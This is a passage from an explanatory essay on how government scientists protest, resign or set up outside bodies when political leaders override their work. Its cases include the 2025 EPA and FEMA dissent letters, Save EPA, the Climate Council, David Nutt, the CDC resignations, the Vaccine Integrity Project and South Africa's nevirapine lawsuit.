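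| FEMA | Over 190 current and former staff, including 14 current employees by name | Spending controls, unqualified leadership, staff cuts and transfers to immigration enforcement | At least 14 on paid leave, one dismissal | Reinstated in December 2025, back on leave a day later, reinstated again in April 2026 |
| EPA | About 270 current and former staff, about 160 signing publicly | Disregard for science, weaker pollution rules and a culture of fear | About 140 on paid leave, then 15 to 20 dismissals and over 50 unpaid suspensions | None by December 2026 |

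The information about outcomes at NIH, NASA and NSF comes from a PEER statement that YubaNet (2026) published. PEER has an interest in making the EPA look like an exception, but the other accounts support that view.

Counts of the EPA dismissals also vary. The agency's largest union estimated in spring 2026 that nine permanent employees and six on probation (roughly, in their first year) had lost their jobs. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* counts seven on probation. Adding those seven to the nine permanent employees would match the figure of at least 16 given by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026). Van Hollen's office gives 20 without explaining the difference.

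### How the EPA punished its signers

EPA staff published their letter to the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, on June 30, 2025. Within two days, his aides had been advised that punishing the signers might be illegal. On July 1, the head of the ethics office wrote that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights". On July 2, Nate Nichols, an employment lawyer at the agency, advised against any action that could look retaliatory, because the letter was probably protected speech. Citing internal emails, Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* that several political appointees received this advice the same day. House Democrats say that hours before the ethics office gave its opinion, a senior official had received a colour-coded list of 215 signatories, marking who probably still worked at the agency.

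On July 3 the agency put 139 signers on leave. Zeldin announced "zero tolerance" for officials who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda. The agency searched signers' computers and email accounts and required them to say whether they had used government equipment to read or sign the letter.

Nichols repeated his warning on August 28. The next day the agency fired Alexander Cole and Stephanie Eytcheson, two probationary biologists at its toxicology laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota. In their lawsuit, which Kaeding covered for Wisconsin Public Radio, they say the agency's own investigation found that they had not used work resources and that signing had not interfered with their jobs. Both had recently received excellent reviews. Cole worked on a database that risk assessors use for thousands of chemicals.

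The agency gave a different reason for firing permanent staff. A termination notice said they held public-facing roles that required "alignment with the agency's communication strategies". The six who have appealed include a biologist, an epidemiologist and a hazardous waste clean-up coordinator, with between one and four decades at the agency. The agency gave most of the other signers it punished a reprimand or two weeks without pay for the same act.

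The EPA has a partial defence. Its press office told Bogardus that Nichols had given preliminary advice about the risk of a lawsuit and had not assessed any individual. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer, pointed out that the agency's leaders may have received other advice or knowingly accepted the risk. *Zeldin pressed on discipline for EPA's critics* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Zeldin defended the punishments at a House hearing in April 2026 and said he had acted "on the advice of counsel".

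An appointee could also reasonably wonder whether employees who publicly oppose "this administration's policies", the phrase used in EPA employees' *Declaration of Dissent* (2025), will carry those policies out. But the EPA could have checked by looking at how the signers did their work. It also said the letter contained inaccurate information but didn't identify any.

The six permanent employees appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. A year later, the board had not announced a decision. Staff on probation had no right to appeal there, so seven of them sued in federal courts in Washington and Illinois in the summer of 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*. *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment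 violations* (Wagner, 2026) reports their claim that the agency chose them because they had fewer protections, not because they had done anything worse.

### Whether the letters changed policy

FEMA is the best candidate. Its staff had criticised a rule requiring the homeland security secretary's office to approve any spending over $100,000. Markwayne Mullin dropped the rule soon after becoming secretary in March 2026 and released more than $1 billion in delayed grants and reimbursements.

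That was seven months after the letter, and the president had fired Mullin's predecessor, Kristi Noem, in the meantime. States were waiting for the money, and hurricane season was approaching. The letter may have helped by putting the complaint on record, but nobody has shown that Mullin acted because of it. His department did not adopt the signers' larger proposal to make FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency.

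The evidence elsewhere is weaker. NIH staff judged a year later that they had not got what they asked for. Congress mostly spared NASA's science budget, as signers there had wanted, but lawmakers of both parties had their own reasons to do so. Within a month of the EPA letter, Zeldin moved to revoke the finding that underpins US climate regulation.

The EPA letter got attention in Congress, though much of it focused on how the signers were treated. Democrats questioned Zeldin about his lawyers' advice and demanded records of the investigation. Van Hollen and his colleagues listed the drinking-water and chemical-reporting policies that staff had criticised, but their request was to reverse the punishments. A government that punishes dissent may therefore suffer some embarrassment but still shift the argument away from its policies.

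Hansen achieved more partly because he asked for less. He complained that press officers were breaking NASA's own rules, and the agency's leaders could fix that without changing any climate policy or admitting that they had ordered the interference. The 2025 signers wanted appointees to abandon programmes that the president had sent them to carry out. A protest's chance of success, *p* in the earlier calculation, is much higher when leaders can deny responsibility for the problem.

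### What the law protects

US federal employees have two main kinds of legal protection when they speak out, and a scientist may qualify for one without the other.

The First Amendment gives government employees some protection when they speak as private citizens. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a court asks whether the employee was speaking as a citizen about a matter of public concern. If so, it weighs her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in working without disruption. The result can depend on her job, since a laboratory biologist's opinions usually disrupt an agency less than its spokesman's do.

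The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what employees say as part of their official duties. A scientist who criticises a policy in a newspaper may therefore have more constitutional protection than one who makes the same criticism in a memo to her manager.

Whistleblower law may cover the memo. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Disagreeing with a lawful policy is not enough by itself. A scientist who writes that a new chemical limit is too weak may only be disagreeing, but if she shows that managers removed a legally required risk estimate, she is reporting a possible violation.

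FEMA's signers had a stronger claim to whistleblower protection than the EPA's. According to Lawyers for Good Government's *FEMA Whistleblowers Reinstated* (2025), they wrote to Congress alleging waste, mismanagement, abuses of authority, illegal acts and dangers to public safety, a list that closely follows the whistleblower statute. FEMA's lawyers advised that both that law and the First Amendment protected them. Nichols relied on the First Amendment for the EPA signers. According to WTOP's *Congressional Democrats call for 139 Environmental Protection Agency workers to be reinstated*, however, House Democrats argued that they were whistleblowers too.

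Good legal advice inside an agency did not settle either case. FEMA brought its 14 signers back in December 2025, but the Department of Homeland Security put them on leave again the next day. In a statement carried by KION, a California broadcaster, the department blamed the reinstatement on "bureaucrats acting outside of their authority". The signers returned for good only under a new secretary.

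Enforcement is slow as well. Employees can take complaints of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, but its inquiry into the dismissals of Cole and Eytcheson was still open more than six months after they complained. In mid-2026 the office's acting head, Jamieson Greer, was also the president's trade representative. A union can normally challenge discipline through a grievance, but the EPA cancelled most of its union contracts in August 2025. *EPA union sues management over contract termination* (Wagner, 2026) reports the union's allegation that the agency did this partly to make it easier to punish the letter's signers.

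Senior scientists may have even less protection. Officials moved into Policy/Career, a new category for policy staff, lose the usual right to contest a dismissal before the appeals board. They keep their constitutional rights but lose the ordinary way of enforcing them, much like the EPA's probationary staff. Agencies can put people in the category on the grounds that their work influences policy, so it may include the researchers whose objections would matter most.

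The administration has also argued that the president's constitutional powers override job protections for some career officials outside the new category. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted this argument for two immigration judges, whom it considered officers with significant policymaking authority, and said it could not hear their appeals. The full federal appeals court that reviews the board has agreed to consider that decision (Candela, 2026, *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*). Two other rulings have since gone against the administration's argument. Chuzi (2026), who represents fired employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that these rulings will help other career staff who received similar termination letters, but the appeals court could still decide otherwise.

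These are rules for federal employees, and staff of private AI companies have to rely on other laws.

### How to dissent with less risk

A signer can't guarantee that she will keep her job. Cole and Eytcheson signed on their own phones outside working hours, and the agency fired them anyway. But preparation can leave an agency with fewer excuses for firing her, and it can give a court better evidence if she challenges the firing.

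1. **Try an internal channel if it leads to someone who could fix the problem.** Hansen's superiors could protect him because they had not imposed the restrictions. A complaint to the official responsible is less promising, though a short written request may still produce a useful record. The researcher should set a date after which she will stop waiting.

2. **See an outside employment lawyer before signing.** Agency lawyers work for the agency. Nichols's advice would have been valuable to the EPA signers in July 2025, but it became public nine months later, and the agency says it released the email by mistake. An outside lawyer can tell a researcher whether she has a right of appeal, whether her claims count as whistleblowing and what she must not disclose.

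3. **Make claims that a stranger could check.** "Managers are ignoring science" is an opinion about many events. A sentence giving the date, the deleted result and the rule that required it is something an inspector can investigate. If an instruction comes by phone, she can follow the NASA press officer's example and send an email confirming it. She should also keep a dated note of her own, without copying confidential material, because the agency may not keep the email.

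4. **Write and sign on personal time and equipment, and say so.** This takes away the simplest charge, misuse of government resources. The letter should also state that signers speak for themselves. Hansen did this in San Francisco, though the inspector general thought listeners would naturally connect his views with NASA. If the letter argues for policies as well as reporting facts, it may affect public trust in the signers' research.

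5. **Find many signers, but don't pressure anyone to give a name.** Of roughly 140 EPA employees on leave, between 11% and 14% lost their jobs. At FEMA, where only 14 current employees gave their names, all of them spent eight months on leave. Large numbers make it costly to fire everyone, but managers can still pick out people without appeal rights, so colleagues on probation have good reason to stay off the public list. One more name on a list of 160 hardly changes the chance of success, yet the person adding it takes on the full personal risk. Most people who sign probably do so because they think they should.

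6. **Plan for a long wait.** FEMA's signers received their pay while on leave. The fired EPA employees did not, and more than a year after the first dismissals they were still waiting for a ruling. A researcher who could not manage that long without her salary may do better to give her evidence to a colleague with savings and stronger job protection.

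## Resigning and continuing the work outside government

The EPA fired Cole and Eytcheson, but other researchers resign, and how they do it affects what they can do next. Someone who resigns quietly stays on good terms with her managers and may be able to return, but nobody outside learns why she left. If she explains her reasons publicly, as Tim Cook did, her departure becomes evidence about the agency. This works best when she knows something outsiders don't, and it rarely works twice because her inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

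A researcher who resigns can have a longer-lasting effect by founding an organisation outside government to take over work that a government has stopped or distorted. This takes far more resources than writing a letter, and she also needs to find somebody who will act on the results.

### Former officials and the EPA, 1981 to 1983

Over Reagan's first two years, Anne Gorsuch and the White House budget director, David Stockman, cut the EPA's budget by 21% and its staff by 26%. Regional offices referred 79% fewer civil cases to headquarters. These figures come from *The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon and colleagues, 2017), a history by members of a group that promotes open government data and opposed Trump's plans for the agency.

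Bill Drayton ran planning and budget at the EPA under Jimmy Carter. In Interlochen Public Radio's *Operation Save EPA* (2022), he recalls that an official in the White House budget office invited him to an early breakfast and warned him about the cuts. Drayton became the first employee of Save EPA. The second was Caroline Isber, who had worked on environmental issues in Carter's White House, and the third was a young lawyer, Terry Dunmire. They worked from a cramped townhouse in Washington without a foundation's backing. Nearly 600 former EPA employees belonged to the group.

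Save EPA depended on people who still worked for the government. Some brought budget papers to Isber at a playground, and others left them at the front desk of an apartment building behind Dunmire's house. The group checked that the papers were genuine, worked out what the figures meant and explained them to journalists. When a television producer wanted the "passback", the budget office's reply to the agency's spending request, Isber faxed it and spent an hour explaining it to the programme's staff. By her account, Gorsuch then described the budget on air in terms the document contradicted, and the programme put the document on screen.

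Employees had current documents but could lose their jobs for discussing them, while former officials could speak freely but no longer saw new documents. Drayton was especially useful because he had prepared budget tables in his old job, and they mean little to someone who hasn't. Neither group could force the agency to hand over anything it wanted to keep, so they also needed Congress.

The first leaks concerned the EPA's budget. On September 29, 1981, the New York Times reported on its front page that the agency's funds and staff might be halved. Two weeks later NBC described a leaked draft that would cut the budget by 43% and research into the dangers of pollution by 63%. Robert Stafford, the Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, said that if the figures were accurate, Congress might as well repeal the pollution laws. The actual cut was about half what the draft proposed.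 Publicity may have helped reduce it, but Gorsuch was also privately fighting the White House over the size of the cuts, and first proposals in a budget negotiation are often extreme.

The inquiries that followed are better evidence of influence. Two House Democrats, John Dingell and Elliott Levitas, used leaked papers to investigate Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. An investigator on Dingell's committee learned that a political appointee had phoned a paint company's lawyer and revealed the least the agency would accept in a settlement. The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges* reports that Hugh Kaufman, a career official, delivered Superfund material to the committees himself. When the EPA withheld other documents, the committees issued subpoenas. The House held Gorsuch in contempt in December 1982, with 55 Republicans voting in favour, and she resigned the following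 March. By late 1983, 21 other political appointees had also left. Rita Lavelle, who ran Superfund, later went to prison for lying to Congress.

Save EPA was not the only cause of Gorsuch's departure. Dioxin contamination in Times Beach, Missouri, alarmed the public in late 1982, and large companies that preferred stable rules were pressing the White House to change course. Gorsuch had also withheld the documents on orders from the administration. According to WVXU's *Permanent capture* (2022), the Justice Department then announced that it would no longer represent her before Congress. She might have stayed much longer if the White House had released the documents.

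bioGraphic's *The Fight for the Heart of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* recounts how former EPA employees founded a similar group, the Environmental Protection Network, in January 2017. Reagan's opponents controlled the House and could issue subpoenas, but in 2025 the president's party controlled both chambers, so a friendly member of Congress who received a leak could ask questions but not compel answers.

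Even so, Drayton's group had far more influence than the model of quitting described earlier predicts. The EPA recovered part of its budget under Ruckelshaus and his successors, and by 1990 its staffing had reached a level that held for nearly two decades. But Reagan's White House still refused to act more forcefully on acid rain, and the historian Richard Andrews, whom Sellers and colleagues quote, concluded that the episode did "deep and lasting damage" to the agency.

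Some of the staff's methods also gave appointees a reason to distrust them. Deb Dalton, then an EPA scientist, and her colleagues made up environmental cases to discuss in the lift when a Reagan appointee got in. This was more a prank than sabotage, and the leaked budgets were real. But appointees who discover that their staff make things up may also stop believing what they say about pollution.

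### Australia's Climate Council

Unlike Drayton, Tim Flannery no longer had an agency to save. He had headed Australia's Climate Commission, which a Labor government created in 2011 to explain climate science to the public. Tony Abbott's new government abolished it on September 19, 2013, saying it wanted to save money.

Flannery and Amanda McKenzie relaunched the commission within five days as the Climate Council, a private body. More than 16,000 people gave over A$1.1 million in ten days, an average of roughly A$69 each (Climate Council, *About Us*). The old commission had received A$1.6 million a year from taxpayers (SBS, *Climate Council nets $1m in donations*). At that rate of spending, the donations would have lasted about eight months.

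The environment minister, Greg Hunt, was pleased. Junkee's *Meet The Climate Council* quotes him as saying the donations proved that taxpayers had never needed to fund the commission. Anyone who successfully replaces a public service may hear the same argument. It was reasonable for the commission, though it would not have been for a weather service, because explaining published research takes expertise and an audience but no special powers.

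The Council has lasted and grown much larger than the commission. The encyclopedia article *Climate Council* gives its 2022/23 revenue as A$7.88 million, with the equivalent of 44 full-time staff. That revenue is nearly five times the commission's annual funding, without adjusting for inflation.

The commission communicated climate information, while the Council now says it advocates policies to cut emissions quickly. In the week of the launch, experts warned in The Conversation's *Loved by the crowd* that the new body might face doubts about its independence. Advocacy makes it easier for a minister to dismiss an inconvenient report as the work of campaigners, even when its science is sound. Donors who give because they want climate action may also be reluctant to pay for a finding that weakens the case for it.

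The Council kept an audience for climate science, but there is much less evidence that it influenced government decisions. In July 2014, ten months after the Council's launch, Parliament repealed Australia's carbon price. Other groups were campaigning for the same policies, so the Council's effect on later governments would be hard to isolate.

### David Nutt and Britain's drug laws

David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the British government on how to classify illegal drugs. In early 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved cannabis from class C to the more serious class B against the council's advice. She cited police pressure and "public concern", according to World Socialist Web Site's *Britain* (2009).

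Smith was entitled to do that. The dispute with Nutt became more serious in October, after he argued in an academic lecture that cannabis and ecstasy were less dangerous than alcohol. Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith as Home Secretary, dismissed him. Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* quotes Johnson as saying he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy". Nutt replied that the two overlap, and that ministers devalue scientists' advice if they exclude them from debate where this happens. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed with Nutt that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco.

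Five of the council's roughly 30 other members resigned. Les King and Marion Walker left first. Simon Campbell, Ian Ragan and John Marsden followed after Johnson met the council and failed to persuade them to stay, according to a news report reposted by Cannabis NI. The members were unpaid and had other careers, so they gave up little by resigning. The law required Johnson to consult the council before changing a drug's class, so if enough members had resigned, he would have struggled to reclassify any drugs.

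The resignations affected the rules on scientific advice. *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership*, a BMJ report, says that after the members left, the government promised to consult on new principles for its advisers. Eminent scientists then objected to the government's draft. The final version, published in March 2010, said advisers could speak publicly about their advice even when it appeared to conflict with government policy. In a response published by the Science Media Centre, Nutt said that trust had to be mutual and that ministers' earlier statements about cannabis and ecstasy had breached the new principle.

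Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs in January 2010 with help from a charity, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. In *Warning*, the charity insisted that the committee was not a rival to the official council and would simply give the public clear scientific information. In the committee's best-known work, published in *The Lancet* that November, Nutt, King and Lawrence Phillips reported scores for the harm that 20 drugs do to users and others, with alcohol scoring highest.

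More than a decade later, the two drugs in Nutt's lecture were still in the same legal classes, cannabis in class B and ecstasy in class A, the most serious. In 2018 the government let specialist doctors prescribe cannabis products, but it did so after two children with severe epilepsy had drawn national attention, so it is difficult to credit the committee with the change. Those who resigned helped win future advisers more freedom to disagree in public, but ministers could still ignore them.

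### The CDC resignations

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who recommend vaccines to the CDC, and chose their replacements. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as the CDC's director in late July, and the administration fired her less than a month later. Monarez told Congress that she had refused to endorse vaccine recommendations without scientific support. Kennedy said she had told him she was untrustworthy, which she called false, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *California hires ex-CDC leaders who were fired or quit under Trump*.

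Several senior officials resigned at about the same time. Two of them, the chief medical officer Debra Houry and the head of the vaccine and respiratory disease centre Demetre Daskalakis, explained why in KFF Health News' *Senior CDC Officials Resign After Monarez's Ouster, Citing Concerns Over Scientific Independence*. Both had grown more uneasy about vaccine policy and cited preparations for ACIP's next meeting.

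Their explanations informed the public but did not stop the policy. ACIP met in September and voted to drop a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four. In January 2026 the government overhauled the childhood vaccine schedule. A federal judge halted these changes in March.

Those who left found employers who wanted their expertise. California Governor's Office (2025) announced that Monarez and Houry would advise a new public health network, for which the state set aside $4 million. Daskalakis became chief medical officer of a community health centre in Brooklyn. Jennifer Layden, another senior official who resigned, joined an association of state and territorial health officials. She told WashU School of Public Health (2026) that she could get less done at the CDC because of staff losses and stalled contracts. An experienced official may achieve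 more by joining an organisation that already has staff and members than by founding a new one.

### Who follows the Vaccine Integrity Project

The main substitute for ACIP's evidence reviews came from the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota, not from the people who resigned. The centre started the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025, two months before Kennedy replaced the committee. By April, the government had already delayed one vaccine advisory meeting and cancelled another. The centre's news service, CIDRAP, reported that an unrestricted gift of $240,000 from Alumbra, a foundation established by Christy Walton, paid for the launch. The Project's staff spent May asking more than 60 people which vaccine work could be done outside government, so they had the beginnings of a plan when ACIP changed.

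They began by reviewing the evidence on that autumn's vaccines against flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). An overview by the Vaccine Integrity Project (2026) lists further reviews on hepatitis B vaccination at birth, the HPV vaccine and whooping cough vaccination in pregnancy. The medical journal *JAMA* published the reviews for autumn 2026, which covered 299 studies.

The Project leaves the recommendations to medical societies. The American Academy of Pediatrics covers children, and three other societies cover adults, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems. Minnesota Medical Association's *National Medical Specialty Societies Offer Vaccine Guidance* (2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, all four recommended the autumn vaccines. The CDC had issued no guidance for the season. Doctors had the societies' advice, but US law ties payment for vaccines to ACIP's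 recommendations. Gounder's *Shots you can't biohack* calls the result an "orphaned recommendation", meaning that no insurer or public programme has to pay for the recommended vaccine.

| Who decides | Whose advice they use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Four medical societies | The Project's reviews | They can advise doctors but can't make anyone pay |
| 22 states | Non-federal groups, including the societies | Naming a source of advice doesn't by itself guarantee coverage |
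| 13 states that require coverage regardless of federal advice | State law | The rule applies only to insurers the state regulates |
| Members of AHIP, the insurers' association | ACIP, under a pledge lasting through 2027 | The pledge is voluntary and excludes employers' self-funded plans, which cover 67% of workers with insurance through their jobs |
| Vaccines for Children, which buys vaccines for more than half of US children | ACIP | The societies' advice has no legal force |

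When ACIP dropped the combined vaccine, for example, the paediatricians' academy kept recommending it. But for six months, uninsured children and those on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, could not get it through Vaccines for Children. They could still get separate vaccines against the same diseases. The judge's order restored the combined vaccine, pending an appeal.

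When a substitute depends on states, its advice also varies by place. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) compares a pregnant woman in Maryland, whose doctor at a large academic centre will probably recommend flu and COVID-19 vaccines, with one in Texas whose doctor follows only the CDC and may not. It also reports a poll in which 50% of adults said they could rely on the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. Many people may therefore be looking for another source, though the poll didn't show whether they had found the Project.

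This makes the Project's independence more important. According to Avalere Health's *Understanding the Scope of CIDRAP's Vaccine Integrity Project*, it began with a mission of "safeguarding vaccine use", so a sceptic could fairly ask whether its staff would publish bad news about a vaccine. Gounder's account of the safety evidence in its 2026 review is encouraging on this point. Three trials of RSV vaccines found no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, but a Scottish study found an increased risk among people aged 74 to 80, and she reports that neither result is conclusive. The Project also publishes its search methods so that others can check how it reached its conclusions.

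Even supporters of this arrangement doubt that it can last. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, said that the medical societies lacked the resources to replace a working ACIP and called their efforts "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) lists pending decisions, including whether to give babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. The health department is taking nominations for new ACIP members until December 31, 2026, and the infectious disease society has encouraged qualified experts to apply. The society's members may soon have to choose between strengthening the medical societies' substitute and returning to ACIP.

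### What volunteers can keep going

Preserving old data is much easier than replacing a committee. Works of the US government carry no domestic copyright, so anyone may copy them. In early 2025, Harvard Law School's library saved more than 311,000 datasets from the federal data portal. A copy preserves the record if an agency deletes the original, but it becomes less useful each month without new measurements.

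Former staff can maintain a public website if somebody pays them for the regular work it requires. NOAA's Climate.gov explained climate science to the public until 2025, when the agency cut the team that wrote it. Rebecca Lindsey, who had managed the site, and several former colleagues used donations to build a successor called Climate.us. They kept their expertise and many of their readers' goodwill, but the satellites and ocean buoys that supply much of the data they explain stayed with the government.

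Reviving a dataset is harder than preserving a copy because someone has to keep adding to it. NOAA stopped updating its record of billion-dollar weather disasters in 2025, and the non-profit Climate Central hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the record at NOAA, to continue the work. He can add new disasters, but his estimates still draw on federal figures such as flood and crop insurance claims. If the government stopped publishing those, he would have to find substitutes or leave gaps.

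Private groups can sometimes take over physical research sites too. Under Stephen Harper, Canada's prime minister from 2006 to 2015, the federal government withdrew from the Experimental Lakes Area, where scientists had studied acid rain and other pollution since 1970. Sellers and colleagues credit a private organisation and the province of Ontario with saving it. The government also closed most of the fisheries department's libraries and destroyed materials from them. Anyone trying to save such materials has to act before they are destroyed and know which ones have no copy elsewhere.

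### What a substitute body lacks

Private groups can't compel people to answer their questions, however much money they have. Harper's government replaced Canada's compulsory long census form with a voluntary one for the 2011 census, and Sellers and colleagues report that data quality fell. A charity running its own census would have had the same problem. The EPA gets greenhouse gas reports from large polluters because the law requires them, and if it stops collecting the reports, those companies could refuse a non-profit's request. Independent AI evaluators similarly depend on companies' permission.

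Legal authority is easier to obtain, because a legislature can give it to a private body. US law already requires insurers to cover certain preventive care that medical societies recommend. The American Academy of Pediatrics writes the guidelines for children's check-ups under an agreement with a federal agency, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists runs a similar programme for women's health. Neither programme covers vaccines, but Gounder points out that Congress could amend the law. A substitute body with supporters in a legislature might seek similar authority, though a later legislature could take it away.

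Funding is a problem even for popular organisations. The Climate Council had to keep persuading people to give after the excitement of its first week, and the Vaccine Integrity Project began with money from a single foundation. Donors can also lose interest when a friendlier government takes office, and a group that dissolves then will have to start again if the next election brings in a hostile government.

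A substitute body may be ignored by the government its founders left. Save EPA overcame this by making Gorsuch's policies politically damaging for the White House, which Drayton described as convincing its political staff that "this is costing you and it's gonna cost you more". That took television coverage and a hostile House of Representatives. Most founders have neither, so they would do better to produce something useful to people who can act without the government's permission. Paediatricians, for example, can follow their academy's vaccine schedule whatever the CDC does. This approach is limited where only the government can act, as in Britain, where moving cannabis out of class B is up to the government and Parliament.

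## Using courts, legislatures, unions and state governments

Even when only a government can act, officials hostile to a researcher rarely control all of it. Judges can order a ministry to change course. Legislators can write a duty into law or restore funding, as Congress eventually did for gun research. In a federal country, states can often set their own policy. Unions have no public authority, but they can bargain for terms that managers have to honour. Researchers seldom hold power in these institutions, so they need an ally who does and who wants to use their evidence.

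### South Africa's courts and nevirapine

Thabo Mbeki, who became South Africa's president in 1999, publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS. His government was slow to provide drugs against the virus, including nevirapine, which lowers the risk that a mother will infect her baby during birth. The mother takes one dose in labour and the newborn gets one. South Africa had registered the drug in 1998, and the World Health Organization approved this use in January 2001, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002). The manufacturer had offered the government a free five-year supply. The government still restricted the drug to a few pilot sites in each province. The Constitutional Court Trust's *Minister of Health and Others v Treatment Action Campaign and Others* describes the government's plan to delay setting up these sites for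 a year. Doctors at other public hospitals couldn't prescribe nevirapine to prevent infection at birth, even if their hospitals had the staff to test and counsel patients.

The Treatment Action Campaign, a movement of people with HIV and their supporters, sued the South African government in August 2001. The paediatrician Haroon Saloojee and the Children's Rights Centre were also parties on the campaign's side. South Africa's constitution obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to give people access to health care. The judges therefore had to decide whether it was reasonable to keep a free, registered drug out of most hospitals, and didn't need to rule on what causes AIDS. Doctors gave sworn statements that they could already have been using the drug.

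The government replied that the drug might be unsafe or produce resistant strains of the virus, that it would do little good without counselling and formula milk, and that judges should not make health policy. The safety argument was hard to make because the government was already giving nevirapine to women at the pilot sites. The High Court ruled for the Campaign in December 2001, and the Constitutional Court rejected the government's appeal on July 5, 2002. Mail & Guardian's *Court rules for nevirapine* (2002) quotes the chief justice, Arthur Chaskalson, as saying the Campaign's anxiety was understandable "because one is dealing here with a deadly disease". According to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, the order required the government to make nevirapine available in hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors and take reasonable steps to extend testing.

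The court did not supervise how its ruling was carried out, and the Campaign had to start contempt proceedings when Mpumalanga province was slow to comply. The ruling also covered only transmission from mother to child. The government didn't adopt a national plan to treat adults until late 2003, after the Campaign had turned to civil disobedience. Saloojee's evidence could help win the case, but it took an organised movement to get the drug into clinics.

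*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) compares the number of people who received antiretroviral drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could feasibly have reached. It estimates that the shortfall led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives. That figure includes delayed treatment for adults, so it overstates what was at stake in the nevirapine case. The estimate most relevant to the lawsuit is the 35,000 babies born with HIV for lack of a prevention programme. They lost an average of about 46 years of life each, or 1.6 million of the 3.8 million years lost in total.

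The economist Nicoli Nattrass had earlier reached a similar total by another method. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports her estimate that South Africa could have prevented 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 if it had used the drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. The two studies cover different years, so their agreement is partly luck. The Western Cape was richer than most provinces, so others might not have matched it. But its programme helped in court because it showed that a province could offer the drug more widely.

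The case took about ten and a half months from filing to final judgment, which is quick for a constitutional dispute. If the estimated 35,000 infections were spread evenly over six years, nearly 500 babies were infected each month, or about 5,000 while the case was under way.

### The paediatricians' lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the US health department on July 7, 2025. Their first complaint challenged only Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s order in May that the CDC stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. They expanded the complaint as the government made more changes, and by February 2026 they were also challenging the replacement of the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee (ACIP), three of the new committee's votes, and a January 5 memo that cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations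 from 17 to 11. Judge Brian Murphy recounts this history in his March 16 order, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

Anyone who sues the government in a US federal court must show that it has harmed them, and being right about vaccines doesn't establish harm. According to History of Vaccines, an educational site, the medical groups qualified because they had diverted staff and money to advising members confused by the new policies. An individual scientist with better evidence might have had no case. That is a practical reason for researchers to work with a professional society, which can often show harm of its own.

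Murphy's ruling was about procedure. The government had changed the vaccine schedule without consulting ACIP and replaced the whole committee without the usual screening of candidates. US law requires advisory committees to be balanced. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the judge found Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy suspended the January memo, the committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) calls this a preliminary victory, because the suspension lasts only while the case continues.

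The government appealed only the ruling on appointments. It accepts in *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that the earlier vaccine schedule stays in force whatever the appeal court decides. So the academy has, for now, kept the part of the ruling that matters most to patients.

The rest looks weaker. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm Murphy had meant to prevent by blocking the appointees. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps in Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge couldn't tell what authority the order relied on. If the appeal court lifts the block, Kennedy can get his committee working again. A government that loses on procedure can often correct it and try again, so even if the block stays, a properly balanced committee could lawfully vote for some of the same changes.

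The ruling also left ACIP without enough members to vote, and the committee had already cancelled two meetings by October. The academy had asked Murphy to stop the committee from meeting, so it was presumably prepared for this. But many insurers and public programmes rely on ACIP, and a court can suspend bad advice more easily than it can replace it.

Suing also takes sustained work. The medical groups had amended their complaint four times by the time Murphy ruled, and his order was the 291st entry in the case file. Meanwhile, Kennedy removed medical societies from ACIP's working groups and called them "special interest groups". When the academy published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, he warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose legal protection against injury claims. Neither move was necessarily a response to the lawsuit, but a group that depends on good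 relations with a department should expect to damage them if it sues.

### States that issue their own vaccine advice

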